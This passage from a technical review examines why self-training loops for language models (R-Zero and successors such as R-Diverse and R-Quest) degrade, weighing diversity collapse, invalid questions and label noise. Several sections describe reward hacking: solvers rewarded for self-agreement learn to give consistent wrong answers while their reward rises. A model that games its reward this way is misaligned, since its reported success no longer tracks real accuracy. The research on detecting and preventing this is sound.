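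Two entropy-control methods, KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, suggest how large this effect could be. When a token is both probable and well rewarded, reinforcement learning can quickly make it dominate. KL-Cov adds a penalty on the tokens where this pressure is strongest, and Clip-Cov blocks the update for a random selection of them. When applied to the proposer, both methods kept the questions within 2% of the ordinary loop's on four measures, including length and the number of distinct numerical values. The larger solver still improved on the ordinary loop by about half as much as it did with dropout, scoring 41.6 with KL-Cov and 41.5 with Clip-Cov. Either these methods improved the questions in a way that the four measures missed, or much of the gain over the ordinary loop doesn't require a visible increase in variety. The smaller model scored 37.0 with KL-Cov and 38.7 with Clip-Cov, compared with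 38.3 for the ordinary loop.

The mask also increased the number of questions of suitable difficulty. In the larger model's final round, the ordinary proposer wrote 510 questions in the range used for training, and the masked one wrote 1,408. For the smaller model, the number rose only from 946 to 1,222. The solver results follow the same pattern, so the larger supply of suitable questions could be the real reason the mask helped. However, the listed settings cap the solver at 20 steps per round with batches of eight. If that means 160 questions, even the smallest pool held more than the solver could use, and the extra supply would explain little.

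When an eight-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a four-billion-parameter solver, the solver averaged 38.8 without dropout and 37.4 with a 15% mask during question writing. Dineen and colleagues attribute the 1.4-point loss to a mismatch in difficulty that the mask made worse. The loss is smaller than its standard error, roughly 1.6 points by the same calculation, so the result shows no benefit from the mask but doesn't prove harm. A small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, did not improve from the loop with or without the mask.

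### Giving the final tasks to a fresh model

Inside the loop, a mask changes the proposer, which changes the solver, which then changes the proposer's reward. To remove this feedback, Dineen and colleagues took the fifth-round questions written by the eight-billion-parameter proposers and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini solve each one. They kept a question only if its stated answer matched GPT-5-mini's, which left 20% to 31% of each set. They then trained a fresh four-billion-parameter model on each filtered set, with no proposer involved.

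| Source of the training questions | Average on seven benchmarks | AMC | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.1 | 25.0 | 25.4 |
| Ordinary loop | 38.2 | 40.0 | 29.8 |
| KL-Cov | 39.4 | 45.0 | 31.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 37.5 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| Vocabulary dropout | 41.3 | 50.0 | 37.1 |

The 3.1-point difference between dropout and the ordinary loop is the best available evidence that the content of the tasks matters in itself. The starting model and the training method were the same for both sets of tasks. Bad labels can't explain the difference unless GPT-5-mini and the proposers often made the same mistakes.

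With checked answers, the ordinary loop's supposedly exhausted questions still raised the fresh model's average by 8.1 points, nearly three-quarters of the 11.2-point gain from the dropout questions. A narrow range of tasks may therefore slow the solver's improvement but not be what stops it, at least for a model that has not already trained on four earlier rounds of similar questions.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the results have no error bars. Every AMC and AIME score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which is consistent with training and testing each model once. The ten-point lead on AMC is four questions out of 40. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov give a rough idea of the noise because their questions closely resembled those from the ordinary loop. The averages for those three sets range from 37.5 to 39.4, so differences of nearly two points may mean little. Dropout's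 lead over the ordinary loop is only slightly larger than that.

The sets may also have differed in size, which Dineen and colleagues do not report. If the check covered everything the proposers wrote, it began with 7,044 questions from the ordinary loop and 4,864 from the one with dropout. If it covered only questions in the training range, it began with 510 and 1,408. Each model trained for three passes over its set, so a larger set meant more training as well as more material.

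The researchers also did not match the sets for difficulty. The dropout questions were longer and contained more distinct numbers. In one, Sarah bakes 120 items, half of them sugar cookies and four-fifths of the rest oat cakes, and the solver must find how many granola bars are left, which takes three steps (the answer is 12). The cookie question from the ordinary loop, about trays that together hold exactly the number she wants, takes one or two. A solver may learn more from longer chains of arithmetic even if they all have the same form. To isolate the effect of variety, someone would have to draw equal numbers of checked questions at each level of difficulty and change only how often they repeat.

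### Repairing broken questions

*Questioning the Questions* tests a rival explanation, that the solver performs worse because so many of its questions are invalid. It compares two training sets of 1,273 questions each, which share the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 are invalid *R-Zero* questions in one set and repaired versions of them in the other. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired the questions, with instructions to keep the mathematical field and change the difficulty as little as possible.

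One copy of the four-billion-parameter base model then trained on each set. Their scores were similar at first and diverged later. The copy trained on the original set finished with an average of 46.54 on seven mathematics benchmarks, and the copy trained on the repaired set with 49.91. The base model had scored 46.17, so training on the original set, which was 40% invalid, produced almost no improvement.

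This is a cleaner comparison than dropout because the questions are matched one to one. Both sets have the same number of questions, and a repaired question usually stays close to the original in subject, so a difference in variety is unlikely to explain much of the result. However, repair both removes a question that could mislead the solver and adds one it could learn from. Training a model on only the 766 valid questions would show which matters more. If it also reached 49.91, the invalid questions must have been doing harm, whereas a score near 46.54 would mean the benefit came from the 507 additional good problems.

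The repaired questions may also contain information from the stronger model. When GPT-5.6-Sol changes a condition to make a contradictory question solvable, the result may be a more instructive problem than the proposer could have written. The same model also checks which questions are invalid. Errors in those checks would make the comparison less accurate, although a bias shared by the checks and repairs would not by itself raise scores on independent benchmarks. Only one training curve is published for each set, without repeated seeds, so there is no direct estimate of how much two such runs would differ by chance.

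### Changing the gate and the rewards separately

Pu and colleagues use programs to avoid needing a stronger model. In their Python experiments, one four-billion-parameter model both proposes and solves *Absolute Zero*'s deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a program's output. The strict data gate requires a program to run and give the same output twice, as in *Absolute Zero*. With the gate off, any response that the software can parse enters the training pool.

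The experiments vary the solver's and proposer's rewards separately, and each reward has a grounded and an intrinsic version. The grounded solver earns reward for matching the interpreter's output. The intrinsic solver earns reward according to how many of its 16 sampled answers agree with each other, whether or not they are right. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate. The grounded version measures success against the interpreter's output, and the intrinsic version measures it against the output that the proposer claimed.

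They then repeated the experiments in an artificial language with 15 operators, two integer variables and one integer output. The base model had never seen this language, and every valid program in it is deterministic. The table gives the accuracy each configuration reached. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
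|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all three solvers trained with the gate learn, while all four trained without it collapse to almost zero accuracy. This difference is far too large for the lack of repeated seeds to matter. With the gate on, even rewarding mere agreement lowers accuracy by only about 0.04. Three configurations with a strict gate are limited evidence that a gate is sufficient under any reward, but they show that a solver can learn from an agreement reward when its tasks are sound.

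The intrinsic solvers failed by exploiting their reward. Any answer earns full reward if all 16 samples give it, and agreement is easier to learn than correct prediction. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy approached its maximum of 1. An intrinsic reward gives no advantage to clean tasks over corrupted ones, because agreement can be highest on tasks that have no right answer.

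The grounded solvers can't gain from agreement, and Pu and colleagues give another reason for their failure. Without the gate, the proposer writes programs with unstable output, for example by printing a set whose order changes from run to run. The interpreter's answer is then not useful feedback for the solver. In the small language, where such programs can't exist, neither grounded solver collapsed. This result fits the explanation, although an uninformative reward explains a failure to learn better than it explains a fall from 0.14 to 0.002. The proposer's updates may also have damaged the solver, because the two roles share weights.

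The small-language scores are much less precise, because each comes from a test of only 150 problems and has a standard error of about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the rises from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63 are modest evidence of learning.

When the solver was intrinsic and the gate was off, the Python run with a grounded proposer collapsed faster than the run with an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer checked against the interpreter writes cleaner, more regular programs, which make it easier for a solver to reach a shared wrong answer. If so, better tasks can speed up reward exploitation when the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct. However, the evidence is one pair of training curves, and in the small language the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 compared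 with 0.18 for the run with the intrinsic proposer.

### How much corruption a loop can tolerate

Pu and colleagues tested settings between the two extremes by letting a share ε of failed programs through the gate, with both rewards intrinsic. At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but dropped to 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

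At ε = 0.40, the model had lost the skill it was practising, but an average that included other kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A similar delay could occur in *R-Zero*, where developers usually watch benchmark averages, but nobody has made the same measurement there.

In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set ε to 0.05. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. They conclude that relaxing the gate does not help even after training has settled. But an ε of 0.05 from the start had done almost no harm. Unless a late change is especially disruptive, this suggests that the accuracy of single runs can differ by as much as 0.2, which makes the exact thresholds in the sweep uncertain.

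### A ceiling under the strict gate

A strict gate prevented collapse, but training still stagnated. In the run with both rewards grounded, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then rose more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused stored problems, and levelled off after that. In the strictly gated run with both rewards intrinsic, only about 0.7% of the proposer's outputs still qualified for training late in the run, or roughly one new task from the 128 proposals at each step.

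Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of usable proposals to the difficulty of the tasks. Admitting up to 20% of broken programs did not raise the share of usable proposals, so the execution check did not cause the shortage. The solver either always succeeded or always failed on most of the proposed tasks. The researchers call this a ceiling on the proposer's capacity and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

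The ceiling is the closest these experiments come to the stagnation we would expect from diversity collapse. But Pu and colleagues did not measure variety, so the rejected proposals could have been copies of tasks the solver had already mastered, or new tasks that were too easy or too hard. Whatever the cause, the solver levelled off at around 0.7 and kept what it had learned, so a shortage of new tasks looks different in this loop from a collapse in accuracy.

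Another experiment suggests that such a shortage can begin with the solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) compares two objectives for training the solver in a loop with a proposer. One, CISPO, quickly made the solver almost deterministic, so that it nearly always or nearly never solved a given problem. This left the proposer few problems of intermediate difficulty to find, and the final solve rate was essentially the same as without a proposer. With the other objective, the solver's answers stayed varied and the proposer could find such problems more easily.

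### What human-written tasks reveal about labels and repetition

Researchers can study label error without a proposer by training on human-written problems with known answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compares the update a model receives from majority-vote labels with the update it would receive from correct ones. For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two updates agreed about as closely as two updates computed from correct labels on different problems.

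Wrong labels can do so little harm because each update combines many problems. If 100 errors each push the weights by one unit in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 10 units, while 100 pushes in the same direction add up to 100. Suppose each response's reward flips from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, independently with probability ε. On average,

noisy update = (1 − 2ε) × correct update.

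At ε = 0.3, the update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its size. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random flips at this rate left the direction intact. When they instead flipped the same share systematically, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost its direction. They also found that the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong.

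The percentage of wrong pseudo-labels in a loop is a poor guide to the damage they do, because it matters more whether the mistakes are alike. Diversity collapse could therefore do harm indirectly, by making the mistakes more alike. If three question types fill more than half of the training set and the solver makes the same mistake on every version of a type, those errors may add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail when a model returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate, but their measurements come from varied human problems, and nobody has tested whether narrowing makes label errors more alike. Even in Wilson and colleagues' runs, training on correct answers finished ahead, so agreement between single updates does not guarantee the same final result.

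Prolonged self-labelling can also fail when the tasks don't narrow. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model on a given set of problems and rewarded it for matching its own majority answer. The model's accuracy improved to a peak, then collapsed just as its training reward suddenly rose. It had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. No proposer took part, so a solver can follow the same path as the intrinsic solvers in Python even when its tasks stay just as varied.

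Repetition alone can be harmless. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on between eight and 2,048 human-written problems with correct answers. With eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on the MATH-500 benchmark before its training reward levelled off at step 170. By then it had trained on each problem about 1,360 times. At the same step, models trained on 2,048 problems did no better on mathematics.

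Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct behaved differently from Qwen. On eight problems, its reward levelled off after 55 steps, with a gain of 10.8 points, and it needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on new ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's heavier pretraining on mathematics. Their evidence is that Qwen also needed more data for graph problems, which are rarer in pretraining text. Nearly all the experiments above use Qwen models on mathematics or code. Repetition may harm these models least, so narrow tasks could do more harm with other models or in other domains.

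Eight problems chosen at random across levels of difficulty differ from thousands of variants of one exercise, and a model that learns quickly from a few problems can still stop improving later. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a self-training method for geospatial reasoning, test accuracy rose from 63.19% to 71.29% over six rounds on a fixed pool of data, but the gains shrank. Substantial gains returned when the researchers expanded the pool. They attributed the plateau to limited diversity, although the expansion also added more data. In supervised training on worked solutions, by contrast, *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found little difference between 50 examples drawn from ten problems and 50 drawn from 50 problems, but the comparison is too small to support strong conclusions about long training.

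### How much of the decline each fault explains

In the ten-round run in *Questioning the Questions*, *R-Zero*'s average score fell from a peak of 49.10 to 34.60, which is below the untrained model's score. A satisfactory explanation has to account for both the lost gains and the further drop below that starting score.

These experiments directly support only the claim that diversity collapse reduces how much a solver improves. The transplant suggests a loss of about three points for a fresh four-billion-parameter model, with an uncertainty that could be nearly as large. In the live loop, the effect of more variety ranged from a small loss to a gain of 4.4 points. None of these experiments made a solver worse than it was at the start by training it on repetitive tasks that were valid and correctly labelled.

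The harm from invalid questions is slightly better established. They lowered the solver's score by about 3.4 points when they made up 40% of the set. That canceled nearly all of the improvement but didn't leave the solver worse than the untrained model. A single training run may understate the harm, because about 72% of *R-Zero*'s fifth-round training set was invalid and the damage could build up over rounds.

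The fall below the starting point looks more like reward exploitation combined with label error. Self-labelling on a fixed set of problems produces the same rise and collapse, and removing the gate lowered solvers in Python from 0.14 to nearly zero. By round ten, *R-Zero*'s majority answers were wrong on almost all of its valid questions, which is what would happen if the solver had learned to agree with itself on wrong answers. A trial from *Questioning the Questions* also supports this explanation. Without feedback on validity, its modified loop collapsed late, but without feedback on novelty it declined only mildly and stayed above the untrained model.

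These figures can't be used to divide the 14.5-point drop among the faults, because they come from different starting points and training lengths, and the faults probably make each other worse. For example, a proposer that repeats a broken template reduces variety and adds wrong answers at the same time. Separating these two effects would take four training sets of equal size and difficulty, one for each combination of varied or repetitive questions and correct or wrong answers, with several fresh models trained on each. If wrong answers did much more damage in the repetitive sets, the loss of variety would matter mainly because it makes errors accumulate.

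## Trials of deduplication and novelty rewards

Several research groups have tried to keep the questions varied during self-training, mostly by changing the proposer's reward. Screening out repeats is an older idea. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues had a language model write instructions for later training and kept a new one only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction in the pool was below 0.7. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. By that test, the question about palindromes below 1000 counts as a copy of the one about primes, while the farm, theatre and chemistry problems count as three different tasks.

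That filter at least compared each instruction with the whole pool. The model also earned no reward for passing the filter, so nothing pushed it to exploit what the filter missed. *Absolute Zero* instead shows the proposer only a few of its earlier tasks and asks for something different. The proposer earns the same reward whether or not it complies.

### A penalty on wording within one batch

*R-Zero* makes repetition costly. If a question belongs to a BLEU cluster C in a batch of B questions, it loses

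penalty = |C| / B.

Suppose that 44 questions in a batch of 100 are the same type of exercise. If BLEU-based clustering puts them all in one cluster, each has 0.44 subtracted from its reward, but if it splits them into 22 clusters of two, each loses only 0.02. This difference can reverse what the proposer learns. For example, one of the 44 might have an uncertainty reward of 0.8, and an unrelated question, alone in its cluster, might have 0.6. When the 44 share a single cluster, the two rewards fall to 0.36 and 0.59, so the update favours the unrelated question. When the 44 are split into 22 clusters, the rewards are 0.78 and 0.59, so the update favours the repeated type.

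The example is close to the real case from the fifth round in *Questioning the Questions*, where at least 40 of the 200 sampled questions belonged to the type that BLEU split into 22 clusters.

The penalty is also calculated on only one batch at a time, so a question type that disappears for one training step can earn its full reward in the next. It isn't applied when the proposer writes the solver's 8,000 candidate questions, which only have to pass the agreement filter.

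### Remembering earlier tasks

In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues changed both what the penalty compares and how far back it looks. The proposer's reward becomes

min(s, 1 − s) − batch penalty − memory penalty.

The batch penalty is still the size of a question's cluster divided by the size of the batch, but the clusters now group questions whose solution programs are similar. For the memory penalty, the loop stores the program embedding of every earlier question that passed the agreement filter. It then finds a new question's highest similarity to any stored question and its average similarity to all of them:

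memory penalty = ½ × [highest − 0.5]₊ + ½ × [average − 0.25]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the closest stored question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.45, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The uncertainty reward is at most 0.5 in this version, so the question keeps no more than 0.2. An exact copy of an old question from a little-used area might have a highest similarity of 1 and an average below 0.25. It would lose 0.25 and could still keep half of the maximum reward. The penalty therefore discourages copying without ruling it out.

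From the second round on, 30% of the solver's training set consists of old questions with their old pseudo-labels. Li and colleagues added this replay because the proposer now keeps moving to new material, and the solver might forget what it practised before. Replay could also help because the pseudo-labels in *R-Zero* become less accurate from round to round, so a question from round one is more likely to have a correct label than one from round five.

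With the four-billion-parameter model, *R-Diverse*'s average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose in every round and reached 52.59 in the fifth. *R-Zero* peaked at 49.07 in the third round and dropped to 42.9 by the fifth. With the eight-billion-parameter model, *R-Diverse* reached 56.46, and *R-Zero*'s best score was 54.69. The pressure for novelty didn't make the questions too easy or too hard. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the previous round got between 47% and 50.5% of each new set right.

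Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method from the smaller model's loop:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full *R-Diverse* | 52.59 |
| Without replay | 51.18 |
| Without the average-similarity term | 50.64 |
| Without the highest-similarity term | 50.60 |
| Without the comparison of programs | 50.50 |
| Without either similarity term | 49.88 |
| Without any memory | 49.62 |

Memory seems to matter somewhat more than comparing programs. But most of the differences between rows are well under a point, and the scores are noisy. The same solver's score on the 2025 AIME, a contest with 30 problems, rose from 6.25 in round three to 16.04 in round four, then fell to 11.04 in round five. The rise in round four alone adds 1.4 points to the seven-benchmark average.

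*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a record of earlier problems but measures novelty in the solver's own internal representations. It does so because problems should be new to the solver, and two problems that an outside encoder represents differently may be the same to the solver. A small "seen detector" is trained to recognise problems the solver has already trained on, and the proposer receives a lower reward for problems that the detector recognises.

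The details are clearest in the version that the researchers in *Questioning the Questions* built from the published description. They averaged the solver's final-layer activations over each question to get one vector. They generated 20,000 candidates per round, twice the usual number, so that the detector could contrast questions used in training with questions held back. The detector learned one central point for the familiar region, scored novelty by distance from it, and contributed to the proposer's reward as

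reward = *R-Zero*'s reward + 0.3 × novelty score.

A single central point describes only crudely what a solver has seen. If half the earlier questions were about handshakes and half about triangles, the centre could fall between the two groups, and a new kind of question that lay there would look more familiar than questions from either group.

Lee and colleagues report that the method prevents the usual decline and lets models improve over many more rounds in mathematics and coding. In the rebuilt version, the detector barely changed the best score over five rounds. Qwen3-4B reached 49.57, compared with 49.10 under *R-Zero*, and OctoThinker-3B reached 28.12, compared with 28.25. But a peak score is weak evidence of whether a method prevents a later decline, and nobody has published an independent run of *OCNR* beyond five rounds.

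### Spreading questions over a fixed map

Prism, the method in Mishra's paper, uses the map of 128 clusters described earlier. It keeps a running count for each cluster, which it updates after every batch:

new count = 0.99 × old count + 0.01 × number of questions in this batch from the cluster.

The counts carry over from one round to the next. At this rate they take 69 batches to lose half their value, and the proposer trains on only 24 batches in the whole four-round run, so in practice the loop forgets very little. A question's rarity compares its cluster's count with the average over all clusters, and the reward multiplies a difficulty gate by a bonus for rarity:

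rarity = exp(−count / average count)

reward = gate × (1 + 5 × rarity).

The gate is 1 − |s − 0.75| / 0.4 when s is between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero otherwise. It peaks at 0.75, so Prism favors somewhat easier questions than *R-Zero* does. Mishra argues that easier questions give the solver a steadier signal.

A question at the ideal difficulty earns a reward of 6 in a cluster with a count of zero, 2.84 in an average cluster and 1.03 in one with five times the average count. Because the formula multiplies the difficulty gate by rarity, a question that the solver always or never gets right earns nothing, however rare it is. Within the permitted range, though, rarity can outweigh difficulty. A question with s at 0.5 has a gate of 0.375 but earns 2.25 in an empty cluster, more than twice the reward for a question at the ideal difficulty in a cluster with five times the average count.

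Prism also starts each proposer as a copy of the latest solver, which has never been trained to write questions. *R-Zero* instead trains each new proposer from the previous one, so a preference for certain types of question can compound from round to round. Prism's solver has been trained on the earlier proposers' questions, so they still influence it, but one proposer's preferences no longer pass directly to the next.

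Prism's questions fell into 107 of the 128 clusters. *R-Zero*'s fell into 65, down from 89 for the untrained model, and one cluster of near-identical polynomial-divisibility problems held 951 of them, almost 50 times the average. The ten fullest clusters held 42.4% of Prism's questions and 79.5% of *R-Zero*'s. Measured by entropy, Prism's coverage is equivalent to about 56 equally common clusters and *R-Zero*'s to about 13. An increase in coverage this large means that the proposer did move into areas it had abandoned, even though the reward and the measurement use the same clusters.

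The effect on the solver is much less certain. Mishra tested the two changes separately and together on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The baseline scored 79.60. Adding the rarity reward raised this to 80.46, restarting from the solver without that reward lowered it to 79.12, and combining the two changes raised it to 81.02. The combined gain is 1.4 points, or about seven problems, and the standard error of a single score at this level is 1.8 points. Mishra describes one greedy answer per problem, so each score should be a multiple of 0.2, but 81.02 isn't. It may be an average over several runs or gradings that the paper doesn't describe.

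### Comparing questions in pairs

*Questioning the Questions* replaces BLEU with a model's judgement. In its method, R-Quest, a frozen copy of the base model judges whether two questions have the same distinctive setup and make the same kind of request. A question that differs from another only in its numbers or wording doesn't count as new.

Comparing every pair in a batch of 2,048 questions would take about 2.1 million judgements. R-Quest compares each question with K others drawn at random from the batch, and one match is enough to cost the question its uncertainty reward. If a share p of the other questions would match, the chance of passing is about

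(1 − p)^K.

The default is K = 8, which needs 16,384 judgements per batch. The researchers also tried 16.

| Share of the batch with the same type | Chance of passing, K = 8 | Chance of passing, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |

R-Quest's penalty is far harsher than *R-Zero*'s, even when BLEU clusters the questions correctly. If one type of question fills 20% of the batch, *R-Zero* subtracts 0.2 from a reward of up to 1, while R-Quest removes five-sixths of the expected reward.

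Before the novelty check, each question has to pass a check on whether it is valid. The solver attempts the question nine times and can answer INVALID if it finds a flaw. If u is the share of attempts that do so, and if novelty is 1 for a question that passed the pairwise comparisons and 0 for one that didn't, then

reward = ½ − u, when u is more than ½

reward = novelty × min(s, 1 − s), otherwise.

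A question that seven of the nine attempts reject earns about −0.28. The agreement score s comes from ten fresh attempts with a prompt that doesn't mention invalid questions. The same validity check then screens the solver's training questions, but the novelty check affects only the proposer's reward.

R-Quest takes meaning into account when it compares tasks, which *R-Zero* doesn't, but like *R-Zero* it compares them only within a batch. The proposer could still return to an old type in a later round, provided the type wasn't too common within a batch. In each of the first five rounds, the five largest types made up a much smaller share of the sample than in *R-Zero*. In round five, their share was 24.0%, compared with 69.0% in *R-Zero*. The researchers measured each round separately, so these figures don't show how often a type came back. The measure also isn't fully independent of the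 reward. A different and much stronger model grouped the tasks, but its instructions defined a type in nearly the same words as the novelty check.

### Editing questions without training a proposer

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, ask whether the loop needs to train a proposer. They start from the result that training with a penalty for moving away from a fixed model multiplies that model's odds of writing a task by exp(reward advantage / β). A loop could aim for the same distribution by sampling questions and selecting among them, without changing the proposer's weights.

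Each round begins with 2,000 new questions from the frozen base model, whose prompt names one of eight topics at random. The same model then rewrites each question, for example by asking for a different quantity, adding an interacting condition or turning the problem backwards. The solver attempts the new version nine times. The new version replaces the old one with probability

min(1, exp((new score − old score) / 0.1)).

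The score is *R-Zero*'s uncertainty reward with a penalty for similar wording. Without the penalty, a question on which six of nine answers agree scores 0.67, and one on which seven agree scores 0.44. A rewrite that raises the score from 0.44 to 0.67 always replaces the original, while one that lowers it from 0.67 to 0.44 does so about 11% of the time. After five passes over the pool, the solver trains on the questions in the agreement range. In one published example, a problem about the remainder of a large power became one about the smallest exponent that gives a certain remainder, and its score rose from 0 to 0.89.

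The repetition penalty is ten times the share of the pool whose wording is close to the question's, so a question with 200 near neighbours, itself included, loses its whole reward. The penalty still uses BLEU and looks only at the current pool, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no memory across rounds. But the base model writes a new starting pool each time, so a preference for one type of question can't compound through the proposer's weights, and the random topics keep any one branch of mathematics from taking over the starting pool. The experiments don't measure variety, so it is unknown whether the questions within each topic become less varied.

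Deng and colleagues report that rewriting puts more questions in the useful range. Over three rounds with the four-billion-parameter model, 69% of the final questions fell in that range, compared with 51% without rewriting. They caution that a higher uncertainty score can come from an ambiguous question as well as from a hard one. Their filter doesn't establish which is the cause, because the model that screens the questions is told not to solve them.

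After three rounds, the average on seven mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

| Model | Untrained | No rewriting | *R-Zero* | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.63 | 45.68 | 45.93 | 47.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.13 | 51.78 | 52.88 | 53.60 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.42 | 27.50 | 25.94 | 28.30 |

Rewriting took 52% to 61% less time than *R-Zero*, which also kept its larger pools of questions for the Qwen models. The column without rewriting is perhaps the most informative, because it shows that a frozen model writing fresh questions on eight topics came within about a point of *R-Zero* on both Qwen models and beat it on OctoThinker. Training the proposer therefore gained little or nothing over three rounds. These runs are too short to show the declines that appear later in *R-Zero*.

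### Why the reported gains differ

Four of these papers report results for Qwen3-4B-Base on the same seven mathematics benchmarks. Mishra gives no overall average, so the Mishra entries are averages of the published scores.

| Source | Untrained model | *R-Zero* | New method | Rounds compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 42.58 | 49.07 | 52.59 | Round three for *R-Zero*, round five for *R-Diverse* |
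| Mishra | 40.34 | 49.93 | 52.52 | Four rounds for Prism |
| *Questioning the Questions* | 46.17 | 49.10 | 51.64 | The best of five rounds for each |
| Deng and colleagues | 43.63 | 45.93 | 47.57 | Round three for both |

The untrained model is the same in every row, yet its average score varies by almost six points. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, it scores 72.60 in Mishra's paper and 88.63 in *Questioning the Questions*. The difference must come from prompts, answer extraction and grading. Li and colleagues recheck answers with GPT-4o, *Questioning the Questions* uses Qwen3-32B, and Deng and colleagues use Claude Haiku. Ranking the four methods by scores from different papers would therefore be misleading, as would comparing their gains over the untrained model.

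*R-Diverse* is the method that two groups have directly compared with *R-Zero* in published work. Li and colleagues found that *R-Diverse* led by 3.52 points. *Questioning the Questions* reports a lead of only 0.72, with *R-Diverse* scoring 49.82 and *R-Zero* 49.10. The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain the difference, because both comparisons use each method's best round out of five. In Li and colleagues' runs, *R-Zero* peaked in the third round and *R-Diverse* in the fifth. The two *R-Zero* scores are almost identical, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how well *R-Diverse* performs.

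The second group rebuilt *R-Diverse* from its description, and their version scored 2.77 points below the original. Small choices that the description leaves open could have lowered the score. Chance could also explain a good part of the gap, since 63% of it comes from AMC and the two years of AIME, which have the fewest problems, and neither group reports repeated runs. R-Quest beat the rebuilt *R-Diverse* by 1.82 points, which is less than the gap between the two versions of *R-Diverse*. Each group also had more reason to tune its own method than a rival's, so it remains unclear which method is better.

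The choice of checkpoint matters a good deal in other comparisons. In Li and colleagues' runs, *R-Diverse* leads *R-Zero* by 1.6 points after three rounds, by 3.5 when each method is taken at its best round, and by 9.7 after five rounds. A developer who stops early would therefore gain much less from *R-Diverse* than one who trains for all five rounds. In Deng and colleagues' runs with the four-billion-parameter model, the choice even reverses the order. Their rewriting method leads *R-Zero* by 1.64 points in round three, but *R-Zero* scored 48.13 in round two, higher than the rewriting method scored in any round. Picking the best round on the test questions themselves also favours methods whose scores fluctuate, because they are more likely to have a round that scores high by chance.

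Mishra's paper describes its baseline *R-Zero* scores as coming from a new run under the same conditions as Prism, but five of the seven match those in Li and colleagues' paper to the second decimal place. Two separate training runs would hardly ever match that closely, so the shared figures probably come from one earlier set of results. If so, part of Prism's 2.6-point lead could come from differences in training or grading.

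### Ten rounds of R-Quest

The ten-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base gives the clearest evidence that feedback on the questions can prevent a decline. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's best result in every round and reached its highest average, 51.92, in the last, when R-Zero scored 34.60. That 17-point gap is far too large to come from grading or chance variation between checkpoints, although each method was run only once.

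In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Li and colleagues write that models with *R-Diverse* keep improving "over many more rounds", but their published curves stop at round five.

R-Quest combines two kinds of feedback, and the researchers also ran it with only one of them. The table gives the best average for each domain over five rounds.

| Version | Mathematics | Code | General reasoning |
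|---|---|---|---|
| Validity and novelty | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |
| Validity only | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| Novelty only | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
| Neither (*R-Zero*) | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
| Both, with a validity judge that never updates | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |

Each kind of feedback raises the peak in all three domains, and validity feedback raises it more than novelty feedback does. Over ten rounds, the version with only novelty feedback collapsed, while the version with only validity feedback did not. Evidently, a proposer that has to keep finding new types of question can still fill the training set with bad questions.

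With both kinds of feedback, the share of valid questions rose from 88.0% in round one to between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four to ten. By round ten, the solver had become strict enough to reject 86% of the invalid questions in the held-out set of 297, but the published figures imply that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. The error rate during training may be lower, because the held-out questions came from *R-Zero* and the solver judged them in one attempt, while the training check takes a majority of nine. If it isn't lower, the validity check reduces variety, because the proposer learns to avoid valid questions that the solver rejects.

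### Help from outside the loop

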